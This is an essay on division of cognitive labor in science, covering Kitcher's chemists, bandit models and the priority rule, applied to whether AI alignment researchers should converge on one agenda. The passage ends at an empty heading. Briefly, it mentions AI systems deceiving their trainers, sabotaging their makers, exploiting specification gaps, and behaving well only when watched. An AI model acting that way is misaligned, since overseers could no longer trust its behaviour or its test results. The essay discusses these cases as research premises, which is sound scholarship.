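# Division of Cognitive Labor and Premature Consensus in AI Alignment Research

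## The problem of spreading research effort over rival approaches

Philosophers of science use the term "division of cognitive labor" for how researchers distribute themselves among different approaches to the same problem. This is now a practical concern in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because researchers have many approaches and don't agree on which will work. If they spread too thinly, no approach may get enough people to succeed. But they can also reach premature consensus, which means settling on one approach before anyone has tested its rivals well enough to judge them.

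### The chemists of 1787

The modern literature begins with an example from the history of chemistry. In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe favored the theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off. By 1804 Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen-based chemistry had replaced it. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Philip Kitcher (1990) invents a case in which, on the morning of April 23, 1787, the evidence supports phlogiston to degree 0.51 and Lavoisier's chemistry to degree 0.49. At noon Lavoisier performs an experiment that swaps the two figures. Every chemist is rational and goes with the better-supported theory, so they all favor phlogiston before noon and all switch to Lavoisier's chemistry once they hear the result.

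No individual chemist has made a mistake, but together they make terrible use of a continent's supply of chemists. All morning, nobody works on a theory that has a 49% chance of being right. Then one experiment shifts the odds by two points, every chemist switches to that theory, and nobody works on the other one all afternoon. Kitcher imagines a "philosopher-monarch" who directs all research and wants the truth to come out in the end. This ruler would prefer some of the chemists to be a little slower to respond to the evidence, so that both theories kept some workers. Kitcher calls the community in the story badly run, even irrational.

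The argument doesn't depend on exact probabilities. It holds even if the evidence supports only a vague range of confidence, and Kitcher thinks it can also hold when one theory is much better supported than the other. Joseph Priestley was still defending phlogiston in the 1790s, when doing so was probably unreasonable, but Kitcher thinks it was no bad thing for chemistry that a few people gave the old theory every last chance. The other example is Alexander du Toit, who kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists had calculations that seemed to show rigorously that no force could move a continent. Priestley is the more telling example because he turned out to be wrong. Du Toit's persistence looks good partly because continents are now known to move, and people deciding which theory to pursue today can't use a rule under which holdouts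 deserve praise only if they turn out to be right.

Kitcher argues that if each scientist follows the evidence alone, the resulting distribution of researchers can differ from the community optimum, the distribution that gives the whole community its best chance of success. His equations show when the two differ and by how much.

### Believing an approach and pursuing it

One obvious way out of the puzzle is for a chemist in 1787 to believe the theory at 0.51 but work on the theory at 0.49. The philosopher Larry Laudan drew this distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it in the 1970s. Accepting a theory means treating it as true. Pursuing it means formulating it more precisely, applying it to new areas, and drawing out and testing its consequences, without any commitment about whether it is true. Duerr and Fischer (2025) take this definition of pursuit from Peter Achinstein in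 *Rationally warranted promise*. Scientists routinely pursue theories without accepting them. Whitt's *Theory Pursuit* gives the example of the many nineteenth-century chemists who used John Dalton's atomic theory in their research while saying they were reluctant or unwilling to accept it.

Pursuing an idea also requires less justification than believing it, so an analogy or a hunch can be a respectable reason to start a project even though it is a poor reason to believe the project's conclusion. Duerr and Fischer compare projects by weighing what a researcher can expect to learn against the effort involved. A long shot that takes a month may therefore be a better project than one that is likely to succeed but takes ten years. It is also much more reasonable to pursue two unproven rivals at once than to believe both.

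Kitcher thinks it is too easy to say that the chemists could share one belief and divide the work. Believing the better-supported theory is rational presumably because the chemist wants true beliefs. But a chemist who wants true beliefs should also work on that theory, since work on a theory that is probably false will probably lead to more false beliefs. All the chemists would then work on the same theory again. Working on the weaker theory starts to make sense only when a chemist looks at what colleagues are doing and cares whether the community finds the answer, whoever finds it. Building that concern into the definition of rationality would close the gap between individual and community only by definition, and someone would still have to persuade real scientists to work on the theory that looks worse.

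In *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer remove part of the difficulty by separating what is worth pursuing for one scientist from what is worth pursuing for a field. A geologist can judge that her field should keep working on continental drift without concluding that she should work on it herself. This answers Thomas Kuhn's argument that a field needs rational people to disagree because otherwise they would all make the same choice at the same time. On their view, everyone can agree that several theories deserve work, and each person can take one. That seems right, but it leaves open who takes the theory that everyone ranks last.

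### Exploration, exploitation and the bandit problem

Kitcher's argument is a little quick about the lone truth-seeker. Working on a doubtful theory is also how a person finds out whether the doubts are justified, and that gives even a solitary researcher some reason to do it. The standard way to make this precise is the bandit problem, a repeated choice among options of unknown success rate, where only the chosen option yields information about itself. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine.)

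Suppose a researcher has two laboratory methods for the same task. Method A works in 50% of attempts and method B in 60%, but she does not know this. She tries each method once and from then on uses whichever has the higher success rate so far. With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, A works on its first trial and B fails. B's success rate is then zero, and A's will fall toward 50% with further use but can never reach zero, so she never tries B again. This sensible-looking rule therefore leads to permanent use of the worse method at least one time in five, and no amount of further work with A will reveal the error.

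In a bandit problem, exploitation means using the option with the best record, and exploration means trying another option to learn about it. Exploration usually gives a worse result, because the option that looks worse usually is. The problem is hard because nobody can tell in advance whether the next exploratory trial will be a waste.

*The Independence Thesis* (Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks 2011) models a scientific community as researchers who face the same bandit problem, in which each option is a theory to test or a method to apply, and who can see their immediate colleagues' results. Always testing the theory that has done best so far fails for the reason just given. A rule that does work for a lone researcher is to test that theory at step *n* with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), and otherwise to pick a theory at random. The random picks grow rarer but never stop, so every theory gets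 as many trials as it needs, and the researcher's chance of testing the best one approaches certainty. The chance of a random pick has to fall slowly enough, because if it were 1/*n*³, the researcher could expect barely more than one such pick even over infinitely many steps.

A research strategy that works for one person can fail for a group. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues prove this with a researcher who cuts back on exploration faster the more colleagues she hears from, since more colleagues means more evidence. Alone, she finds the best theory, but in a community of people like her, everyone may stop exploring too soon and get stuck on an inferior one. The paper also proves that a strategy can fail for individuals and work for a group. Researchers who occasionally test a favorite theory regardless of its record, and otherwise follow the best theory so far, can each get stuck when working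 alone. But in a connected community where every theory has at least one partisan, they all end up on a best theory, because someone keeps testing it and the good results spread.

This is a formal version of Priestley's stubbornness, and it has two large conditions. Every option needs a partisan, and the right approach will lack one if nobody has thought of it or nobody will fund it. The theorems also describe what happens as the number of trials goes to infinity. Under the slowly falling rule above, only six or seven of the first thousand tests are random picks, so the theorems offer little reassurance to a field with a deadline. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, also doubt claims that a real group succeeded because its members were irrational. Their main example is the information cascade, where people copy earlier choices, which they argue makes more sense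 as a form of cooperation.

A community also has a free-rider problem that a lone gambler does not. Whoever tries the doubtful option spends the time and effort, while everyone who reads the paper learns from the result. Each member therefore has some reason to wait for someone else to explore.

### What alignment researchers are betting on

Lau and Irving broadly define alignment as ensuring that AI systems do what humans want. Their definition comes from *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, the write-up of a talk that Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave in October 2025. They concede that it leaves questions open, such as which humans and what "want" means. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces concern about alignment to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they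 put into a machine is the one they really desire.

An alignment agenda is a line of research with its own account of how to get there. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) catalogs dozens of them, many with the reasoning on which they rest. Five give a fair idea of the range:

- Iterative alignment, which most AI companies practice, adjusts a model's training until its behavior looks right, and bets that progress will be smooth and that models will not easily deceive their trainers.
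- Interpretability bets that researchers can work out the computation inside a model well enough to predict what it will do in situations nobody has tested.
- Scalable oversight bets that people can supervise work too complex for them to check directly, if other AI systems help them, for instance by debating the answer.
- AI control assumes that a model may be working against its makers, and bets that monitoring and restrictions can still get useful work out of it while preventing sabotage.
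- Guaranteed-safe AI bets that a system can produce outputs with a quantitative guarantee that they meet a formal safety specification, given a mathematical model of the world.

Some of these approaches rest on contradictory premises. Iterative alignment assumes that early deception is hard for a model, while control research prepares for a model that is already trying to deceive. Lau and Irving describe the underlying uncertainty as one between two possible worlds. In "Adversaria", a capable system will find and exploit any gap between what its makers specified and what they meant, so a defense has to hold in the worst case. In "Basinland", the task is to steer training into a good region, after which partial methods are enough. They do not claim to know which world we are in, and the right research strategy depends on which it is.

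Alignment researchers are also working on somewhat different problems. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals that the word "alignment" covers: that a system reliably does the task its developers intend, that it does not worsen harmful social trends, and that it does not pursue goals of its own against human interests. Progress on one can set back another. Training a model to make fewer false statements serves the first ideal and often the second, but someone worried about an AI takeover may object that it makes a possibly hostile system more competent. Kitcher's argument assumes for simplicity that everyone shares a single goal, and Kitcher says that the problem only gets more complicated when they don't, as is the case in alignment.

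### Converge or stay plural

Alignment researchers disagree about whether to concentrate on fewer agendas or keep many going. People who favor convergence hold that researchers should work on whatever they judge most promising, even if many of them choose the same agenda. They see agreement among experienced people who started with very different views as a sign of progress, and they think diversifying for its own sake sends good researchers to worse projects. Some add that timelines, or estimates of how long until AI systems match or exceed people at most intellectual work, are too short for anything else.

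The view that alignment researchers should pursue many approaches dates back at least to the Future of Life Institute's *Portfolio approach to AI safety research* (2017), which holds that a line of research is worthwhile if it helps to cover the space of reasonable assumptions. Its example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose mathematical work on idealized reasoners (now called agent foundations) was controversial but rested on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. Lau and Irving likewise favor many disparate bets, in a field that has so far put most of its effort into a handful of approaches. Supporters of this view fear that early promising results can lock a homogeneous group into an approach that is ultimately inferior, as *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) describes. Lock-in here means that no single researcher would benefit any longer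 from leaving the common approach, even if another approach is better.

The phlogiston and oxygen theories that chemists debated in 1787 could not both be right, but an AI developer can use several safety methods on the same system and hope that one catches what another misses. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that this works only to the extent that the methods fail under different conditions. So part of the case for variety depends on how correlated the methods' failures are, and would remain even after the field had identified its single best method.

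### What kinds of evidence there are

The evidence on whether alignment researchers should converge on one approach or spread their effort over several is indirect and comes from quite different sources. An experiment that settled the question would need two copies of the field, one that had converged and one that had not, so nobody can run it.

Analytic models like Kitcher's show exactly which assumptions lead to a conclusion, so critics know which ones to dispute, but they cannot show that a real field meets those assumptions. Simulations can model communities of many researchers who learn from one another over time, for which the algebra becomes too hard. Their results may depend on settings that the modeler picked for convenience, so it is important that other people rerun the simulations with different settings. Group experiments test whether actual people, or AI agents, behave the way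 modelers suppose, though usually on short puzzles with no careers at stake.

Publication records cover real careers in many fields, but they make it hard to separate cause from effect, because a field may have concentrated on one approach after that approach had already proved itself. Historical cases run for decades and have known endings, so they best show how a consensus forms and breaks. They are also a biased sample, because people are more likely to remember the dissenters who were right. Data on the alignment field, such as headcounts, funding and surveys, are the only direct evidence of how its researchers are distributed now, and they can show whether the field resembles the communities in the models.

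## Kitcher's model of how many should work on each method

Kitcher models a choice between methods before returning to rival theories such as phlogiston and oxygen, because the algebra for theories is more complicated. In his example, which is based on DNA, chemists want to find the structure of a very important molecule. Method I is to take X-ray photographs and use them to rule out possible structures. Method II is to guess and build toy models. The chemists all agree that an individual has a better chance with method I, so, being rational, they all use it. But only method II could have succeeded, so they still haven't found the structure.

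### When each extra person adds less

A return function is the probability that an approach succeeds, given the number of people working on it. Kitcher assumes that this probability is zero when nobody works on a method, rises as people join, and levels off at a ceiling that no amount of labor can raise. (It need not always rise. If the method is to observe sensitive animals, a crowd of observers may disturb them.) The simpler of Kitcher's two return functions is

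*p*ᵢ(*n*) = *p*ᵢ(1 − *e*^(−*kn*))

Here *n* is the number of people on method *i*, *p*ᵢ is the method's ceiling, and *k* measures how quickly adding people brings the method near that ceiling. With *k* = 0.1, the first 23 people bring a method to 90% of its ceiling, and the next 23 bring it to 99%.

Suppose the community has *N* people, with *n* on method I and the other *N* − *n* on method II. Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the community's chance of an answer is just the sum of the two chances:

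*p*₁(1 − *e*^(−*kn*)) + *p*₂(1 − *e*^(−*k*(*N* − *n*)))

Moving one more person to method I raises the first term by about *kp*₁*e*^(−*kn*) and lowers the second by about *kp*₂*e*^(−*k*(*N* − *n*)). At the best split these are equal, since otherwise moving someone would help. Taking logarithms gives ln *p*₁ − *kn* = ln *p*₂ − *k*(*N* − *n*), and therefore

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

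If method I is better, the community should divide whenever this *n* is less than *N*, or equivalently when ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ < *kN*. A large workforce, methods that respond quickly to labor, and a small gap in promise therefore all favor dividing.

With 100 chemists, *k* = 0.1, *p*₁ = 0.6 and *p*₂ = 0.3, the formula gives *n* = (10 + 0.693)/0.2 ≈ 53. So 53 people should use method I and 47 should use method II, even though method I is twice as promising. Their chance of finding the structure is 0.89, compared with 0.60 if all 100 use method I. The last few dozen people on method I add almost nothing, because its chance of success is already close to its maximum of 0.6 without them.

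The exact split hardly matters here. With anywhere from 30 to 80 people on method I, the community's chance of success is above 0.85, but it drops if no one works on method II.

Kitcher's assumption that the two methods cannot both succeed is the one most favorable to dividing labor, because method II then succeeds only where method I would have failed. He makes it to simplify the algebra and reports that similar qualitative conclusions follow without it. If the methods instead succeed or fail independently, the best split is about 56 to 44 and the chance of at least one success is only 0.72. If method II can work only where method I also works, a community that already has enough people on method I gains nothing from adding method II. Correlated failure, which Dung and Mai raise for AI safety methods, therefore weakens the argument for dividing labor among methods as well as the argument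 for combining them in one system.

### How prize-seekers divide themselves

No philosopher-monarch assigns chemists to methods, so Kitcher asks whether self-interest could distribute them instead. He imagines a neighboring country whose chemists are ruthless egoists who want only the prize for finding the structure. (The priority rule, which gives credit to the first discoverer, gives real scientists a similar motive.) If a method succeeds, everyone who worked on it has an equal chance of the prize. Each of the *n* chemists on method *i* therefore wins with probability *p*ᵢ(*n*)/*n*, the method's chance of success divided by the number of chemists working on it.

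Suppose all 100 chemists start on method I. Each has a 0.60/100 = 0.006 chance of the prize. The first to leave would have method II to herself, with a chance of 0.3(1 − *e*^(−0.1)) ≈ 0.029, so leaving makes her more than four times as likely to win. Others follow until nobody can gain by switching. When both methods are near their ceilings, that happens where *p*₁/*n* ≈ *p*₂/(*N* − *n*), or

*n* ≈ *p*₁*N* / (*p*₁ + *p*₂)

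This gives about 67 to 33. If we check the last few moves one person at a time, they stop at exactly 68 to 32. The community's chance is then 0.89, less than a percentage point below the best possible. The egoists do far better than the truth-seekers, who all stayed on method I.

Too many prize-seekers still choose the better method. At the ideal split of 53 to 47, a chemist on method I has a 1.1% chance of the prize and a chemist on method II has about 0.6%, so people on method II want to switch. Switching barely raises the chance that method I succeeds, and mostly reduces the chance of winning for the people already there. Prize-seekers respond to the average return per person, but the community needs people to go where one more person most increases its chance of success.

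Kitcher's result also requires *k* to be large. Keeping the other numbers the same and making the methods slower to respond gives:

| *k* | Best split | Chance of success | Prize-seekers' split | Chance of success | Chance with everyone on method I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53–47 | 0.89 | 68–32 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 67–33 | 0.59 | 91–9 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 85–15 | 0.39 | 100–0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
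| 0.005 | 100–0 | 0.24 | 100–0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

At *k* = 0.02, researchers who each seek the prize achieve only about half of the gain possible from dividing between the methods. At 0.01 they all choose method I, but even a perfect split would raise the chance of success by less than a percentage point. At 0.005 everyone should work on method I, because 100 people are too few to get even one method halfway to its ceiling. The model therefore supports spreading out when the leading approach is close to saturated and concentrating when it still needs more people. A near deadline has the same effect as a smaller *k*. Applying the model to alignment agendas would require knowing how much the next researcher adds to each one, which is harder to find out than which agenda looks best.

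### Approaches that need a critical mass

Returns that shrink from the first person onward may be unrealistic. A method may go nowhere until enough people work on it, then improve quickly, and level off later. Kitcher's other return function has this S shape. If *M* is the number of people who bring a method to its ceiling, then

*p*ᵢ(*n*) = *p*ᵢ(3(*n*/*M*)² − 2(*n*/*M*)³) for *n* < *M*, and *p*ᵢ(*n*) = *p*ᵢ from there on

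Kitcher writes *M* as *kN*, where *k* is a fraction of the community. A small *k* here means the method needs few people, whereas in the simpler function a large *k* meant the method responds quickly.

If the community has enough people to bring both methods to their ceilings, it should. If it has too few to staff even one method fully, it should put everyone on the better one. In between, the best plan may leave both methods understaffed. Suppose again that there are 100 people and the ceilings are 0.6 and 0.3, and that each method needs 60 people to reach its ceiling. Fully staffing method I and giving method II the other 40 yields a 0.82 chance of success. Putting 54 on method I and 46 on method II yields 0.84, because the last six people on method I add less there than they would on method II.

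Self-interest works worse with these functions. Suppose each method needs only 20 people, so the community could easily staff both, but everyone starts on method I. Each chemist has a 0.006 chance of the prize. A chemist who switched to method II alone would have a chance of only 0.002, because one person can hardly make that method work. Nobody switches, so the community is locked in to method I, and its chance of success stays at 0.60 when it could be 0.90.

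If three chemists leave together, however, each has a chance slightly above 0.006, which makes the move barely worthwhile. A fourth then gains by joining them, and so do others, until the community settles at 67 to 33, with both methods fully staffed. Kitcher's remedy is therefore a laboratory head who switches methods and takes the graduate students along. A big enough laboratory can even fully staff the neglected method by itself. Kitcher concludes that some "local autocracy" can make a scientific community more flexible. The same power could also move a group in the wrong direction, but the model doesn't account for laboratory heads with bad judgment.

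Kitcher says that large communities get stuck, or more exactly those in which *kN* is too big. The more exact version is right. With *k* fixed, doubling the community also doubles the number of people each method needs, so a lone deserter makes even less difference. But the number of people needed to make a method work should depend mainly on the problem. If it stays at 20 however large the community is, growth eventually frees the community. Once about 276 people are sharing the prize on method I, each one's chance is so small that even a lone deserter does better. A large field gets stuck when the alternative requires a large coordinated effort, not merely because the field is large.

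### From methods to theories

For the chemists of 1787, Kitcher compares putting everyone on the likelier theory with giving both theories enough people for a fair trial. The comparison uses these quantities:

- *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the probabilities that each theory is true. They add up to 1, and *q*₁ is slightly larger.
- *p* is the probability that a true theory, given enough people, overcomes the problems that currently count against it.
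- *u*₁ is the value of having had everyone on the true theory. Having had everyone on the false one is worth −*u*₁.
- *u*₂ is the value of dividing the labor and settling the dispute. It is positive but smaller than *u*₁. If the dispute stays open, the value is zero.

Putting everyone on the likelier theory has an expected value of *q*₁*u*₁ − *q*₂*u*₁, or (*q*₁ − *q*₂)*u*₁. If the community divides, it settles the dispute when the true theory overcomes its problems, whichever theory that is. The expected value is therefore *q*₁*pu*₂ + *q*₂*pu*₂, which is just *pu*₂ because *q*₁ and *q*₂ add up to 1. Dividing is better when

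*pu*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂)*u*₁

If the two theories have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the right-hand side is only 0.02*u*₁. Even if settling the dispute by dividing is worth only half as much as having backed the true theory from the start, dividing is better as long as *p* is above 0.04. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and the other values stay the same, dividing is never better, because *p* would have to be above 1. The inequality therefore strongly supports dividing researchers between nearly tied theories, but gives much weaker support for keeping some on an unlikely theory, as in Priestley's case.

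The result also depends heavily on the value of −*u*₁ assigned to everyone backing the false theory. If that merely wasted everyone's time and had a value of zero, the condition would be *pu*₂ > *q*₁*u*₁, and the chemists of 1787 could not meet it with *u*₂ at half of *u*₁. Kitcher says these values can be adjusted to fit the case. In alignment, a mistake shared by the whole field could do far more harm than −*u*₁ represents. That would favor dividing even when one theory is well ahead, provided that an unresolved dispute is much less dangerous than a shared mistake.

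Self-interest can also produce a good division of labor here. If chemists want to be remembered as early champions of the winning theory, they settle at a split of *q*₁ to *q*₂, or 51 to 49 in a community of 100. That split is also a community optimum, as long as both groups are large enough to give their theories a fair trial.

### Do researchers know enough to divide themselves?

Kitcher's prize-seekers need to know how many people work on each method and how its chance of success depends on that number. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) tested what happens when researchers lack this knowledge. They simulated 500 researchers choosing between two projects with the same maximum chance of success and the same reward, but one project needed more people. The simulations used a reward scheme from Michael Strevens, a philosopher who extended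 Kitcher's approach. This scheme rewards each researcher according to how much she adds to her project's chance of success, so the simulations do not directly test Kitcher's lottery.

Muldoon and Weisberg placed the researchers at random on a 35-by-35 grid whose edges wrap around, and let each see only colleagues within a set distance. When everyone could see everyone, the researchers divided themselves much as the earlier models predict. When the distance fell to 12 units, so that each researcher saw a little over a third of the field, most chose the easier project, although a field of 500 had enough people to put more on the harder one. Below 7 units, where each saw about an eighth of the field or less, nobody worked on the harder project. Each researcher saw only a few people on the easier project, concluded that it was understaffed, and joined it along with hundreds of others making the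 same mistake.

Real researchers know that they don't see their whole field and could try to estimate the rest. Muldoon and Weisberg reply that a scientist's colleagues are a biased sample, since people mostly talk to others with similar interests, and that even an unbiased sample would give only proportions, while the model requires actual numbers. They accept that researchers in a small, close-knit field, such as the one that searched for the structure of DNA, may know almost exactly who is working on what. Where researchers don't know how many people work on each project, somebody can easily count them and publish the result.

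They then gave the researchers different beliefs about how easy each project was, keeping the average belief correct. This caused less misallocation. In the main version, 1% of researchers ended up on the wrong project when beliefs varied a little, and 7% did when the standard deviation of the beliefs was as large as the true value for one of the projects. When one project was much easier than the other, the highest figure was nearly 12%. The errors usually favored the easier project, but in a community of 50 about 17% were misallocated toward the harder one. Muldoon and Weisberg call the misallocation considerable, but they measure it by counting misplaced researchers. In the example of the 100 chemists, moving a dozen people away from the ideal split lowers the community's chance of success by less than a percentage point. However, the simulated researchers had an easier task than alignment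 researchers do, because they all knew each project's maximum chance of success, which alignment researchers disagree about.

Muldoon and Weisberg also doubt that a project has an objective chance of success between zero and one. Phlogiston chemistry could never have explained combustion correctly, so its chance was always zero, whatever people believed in 1787. They conclude that the probabilities must be the bets scientists are willing to make, and see no reason why everyone should make the same bets. Their doubt about objective chances does limited damage to Kitcher's model, because he defines the chances relative to what the community knows at the time, such as how often each method has worked on similar molecules. New approaches have no such record, so disagreement over which bets to make is still a problem for them.

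Disagreement can also help, as Kuhn argued. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) cites the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who makes a similar point against Kitcher's model. In that model, truth-seekers concentrate on one method partly because they have identical opinions. The danger of such concentration is greatest in a field whose members agree, especially if they agree on the wrong method.

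Kitcher anticipated the complaint that scientists don't know these probabilities. He replied that philosophers who study evidence routinely replace a scientist's rough sense that one theory is likelier with an exact number, and that he does the same with the rough sense that a method is overcrowded, or hopeless without more people. In his view, adding realism would mainly complicate the algebra. Muldoon and Weisberg answer that slightly more realistic models behave in qualitatively different ways, so the simple ones can't explain how real communities divide their labor. Their simulations of scientists with limited vision support that answer. Kitcher's reply works better for the community optimum, because the argument for putting some people on a neglected method doesn't depend on whether those people can calculate the optimum.

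### Funders, skills and recognizable success

Viola, again following Goldman, points out that funding agencies also steer research, even though no monarch commands it. For example, the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project, which set out to simulate the brain on computers from single neurons upward, as one of two flagship research projects. In July 2014, almost eight hundred scientists signed an open letter asking the Commission to reconsider how it allocated the money, because they feared that the project would crowd out research on higher brain functions. Like Kitcher's laboratory heads, such a funder can bring a neglected approach to critical mass in one step, but it can also overcrowd an approach that few researchers would have chosen themselves.

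Kitcher's chemists also need no time or effort to switch methods. Viola argues that real researchers are more like a thick liquid than a frictionless one, since changing methods can take weeks or months of retraining. It is therefore easier to create variety when people are trained and hired than to move them later. Hiring can also make an imbalance permanent, because a department of Copernicans is unlikely to appoint a Ptolemaic astronomer.

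The model also depends on scientists sharing a standard of success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) describes simulations by De Langhe and Greiff in which competition for credit no longer produces the best division of labor once scientists hold different standards for what counts as an acceptable problem or method. This matters for alignment because, as Jha and colleagues argue, people there use one word for several goals.

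Finally, Kitcher assumes that everyone can tell whether an answer is correct. For theories, he assumes that one which overcomes all its problems is true, which he calls very optimistic. Chemists can check a proposed structure against new measurements, but alignment researchers may be unable to run the decisive test, because a method that works on today's models could fail on a more capable system that has learned to behave well only when watched. If a field adopts the first method that appears to work, each extra approach adds a chance of a false success as well as a real one. Spreading researchers across methods then helps only if they keep testing one another's methods after one of them seems to work.

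## The priority rule as an incentive to spread out

Real scientists compete for credit under the priority rule, much as Kitcher's chemists compete for a prize. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz fought over who had discovered calculus first, and in 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton documented many similar disputes. The credit can be a Nobel Prize, a promotion or a disease named after the scientist, and *Novelty vs. Replicability* (Romero, 2017) gives Parkinson's and Alzheimer's as examples of such names.

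Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defends the rule as a way to distribute researchers across research programs. His definition, which Rubin and Schneider (2021) quote in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, has two parts. Scientists are rewarded only for what they achieve, whatever their effort or talent, and only the first discovery of something counts as an achievement. Under the second part, a team that finishes a week late gets nothing, though it may have worked just as hard and as well. Strevens argues that this apparent harshness is useful because it brings the number of researchers on each program close to what is best for society.

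### Three ways to reward researchers

If a community rewards effort or talent, a researcher gets the same reward whichever program she works on, so she has no reason to leave a crowded program for a neglected one.

A second scheme, which Strevens calls Marge, rewards each researcher for what she adds to her program's chance of success. Under this scheme, which Muldoon and Weisberg used in their simulations, researchers join whichever program one more person would help most. This avoids the overcrowding that Kitcher's equally shared prize produces. Rewarding every program that succeeds, even if it succeeds second, gives researchers the same incentive on average.

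Under the third scheme, Priority, only the program that succeeds first gets any credit, and its members share it according to their contributions.

Marge works well when each success has its own value, for example when one program seeks a malaria vaccine and the other a tuberculosis vaccine. If both seek a vaccine for the same disease, the second success adds little. Work on either program then matters only if the other fails, and the less promising program is more likely to fail. Society should therefore move some people to the better program, but under Marge they have no reason to go, because they get the same reward even if the other program makes their work redundant. Under Priority they risk losing the race, and the risk is greater for those on the weaker program.

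For example, take 30 researchers and two programs that succeed or fail independently, with Kitcher's simpler return function and *k* = 0.1. Program A's chance of success can rise to at most 0.9 and program B's to 0.6.

| Arrangement | Researchers on A and B | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on A | 30–0 | 0.855 |
| Marge | 17–13 | 0.851 |
| Priority, if either is equally likely to be first when both succeed | 18–12 | 0.856 |
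| Priority, if A is always first when both succeed | 26–4 | 0.866 |
| Best split | 24–6 | 0.868 |

Under Marge, so many people work on B that the community does slightly worse than if it had ignored B. The priority rule moves people in the right direction, but how many move depends on which program tends to finish first. Only one person moves if both programs are equally likely to finish first, and slightly too many move if A always does.

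The values in the table differ by less than two percentage points, so the choice between Marge and Priority matters much less here than the choice between one method and two did for Kitcher's chemists. Unlike Kitcher's two methods, the programs in Strevens's argument for Priority can both succeed, which makes a second program less valuable.

Many real cases fall in between. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens gives the example of a disease with two cures that help partly different patients. Having both cures is worth more than having either one alone, but less than the sum of their separate values. Priority gives the second team too little credit, and Marge gives it too much.

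### Herding

In the 2013 paper, Strevens examines how the priority rule might fall short. He defines herding as one program ending up with far more researchers than the optimum. One cause is a shared bias: if researchers favor a program for reasons unrelated to its merits, too many will join it. Each new arrival leaves less credit for the next, which slows the rush. Strevens concedes that this "braking effect" only reduces the problem, because the favored program still attracts a larger share of researchers than it deserves.

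Strevens doesn't expect funders to fix this. Agencies such as the US National Science Foundation encourage work in neglected areas, and their grants determine where many junior jobs are, but he considers their influence minuscule compared with that of an imaginary superintendent who could assign every scientist to a program. That may be true of a large science with many funders, but it is less likely to be true of a small field or an expensive project like the Human Brain Project.

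### Rivals who choose projects that are too similar

In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) had already reached a less favorable conclusion about winner-takes-all research. They model two research teams, each choosing a project. Teams with more similar projects are more likely to succeed or fail together, and more unusual projects cost more. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the team that produced it receives that whole benefit. Even so, the teams choose projects that are too similar.

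To see why, suppose a team is considering a more unusual design that would lower its own chance of success by 2 percentage points and the chance that both teams succeed by 3. The chance that at least one succeeds would rise by 1 point, so society would gain. The team would lose 2 points and get back only about 1.5, since it would have won about half of those double successes anyway. Its rival would gain the other 1.5 because it would succeed alone more often. The team's chance of winning would therefore fall by about half a point, so it keeps the ordinary design.

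Softening the competition would weaken the incentive to spread out. If the runner-up received half as much as the winner, the team in the example would lose less by finishing second and would get back only 0.75 points for being different. Dasgupta and Maskin's formula for projects that simply succeed or fail has the same implication, because the bias toward similar projects shrinks as the reward for succeeding alone grows.

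Their result is compatible with Strevens's. Strevens takes the programs as given and asks how many people join each, while Dasgupta and Maskin let researchers choose how different to make their projects. The priority rule could send a reasonable number of people to each of two programs and still leave everyone within a program doing nearly the same thing. Dasgupta and Maskin call their conclusion tentative, though they end by complaining that academics "work on projects which are far too similar".

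### Discoveries that nobody checks

Strevens describes the races that suit the priority rule as "winner-contributes-all", meaning that the first discovery brings great benefits and the second brings none. Romero objects that in experimental science this is true only if the first result would replicate. A scientist gets the credit once a journal publishes the result, and reviewers check the methods without rerunning the experiment, so the winner can get all the credit for a wrong result.

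Published findings often fail to replicate. Romero cites a large project in which only about 39% of published psychology findings replicated. When the biotechnology firm Amgen tried to repeat 53 landmark studies in preclinical cancer research, it succeeded with 11% of them. Papers that failed to replicate had received about as many citations as papers that did replicate.

Checking results before publishing takes time and effort, and the priority rule gives scientists no extra credit for it. This is a difficulty for the reply that they should make sure of their results first. Colleagues also have good reason to distrust a researcher's replications of her own work. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, that seemed to show that people can sense the future, and nobody could easily say what was wrong with them.

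Romero argues that scientists also get little credit for checking other people's results, so wanting to build on a result may not lead them to check it. A successful replication isn't new, and a failed one is hard to publish because a negative result is usually inconclusive. Three laboratories tried to replicate one of Bem's findings and failed, and the journal that had published Bem rejected their paper because it did not accept direct replications. In the social sciences, fewer than 1% of published findings are direct replications.

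A defender of Strevens could also say that a false finding was never an achievement, so the rule as he defines it gives no credit for one, and the fault lies with journals that award credit too early. This defends his definition, but scientists still face the incentive that journals actually provide. Dasgupta and Maskin also treat independent confirmation as separate from repeating a discovery, so their model, like Strevens's, does not cover who should do the checking. Romero accepts that the priority rule may spread people efficiently over new projects, but he objects that it produces too few well-tested theories, mainly in today's experimental sciences and less in the physics and mathematics that Merton had in mind.

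### How much scientists lose by coming second

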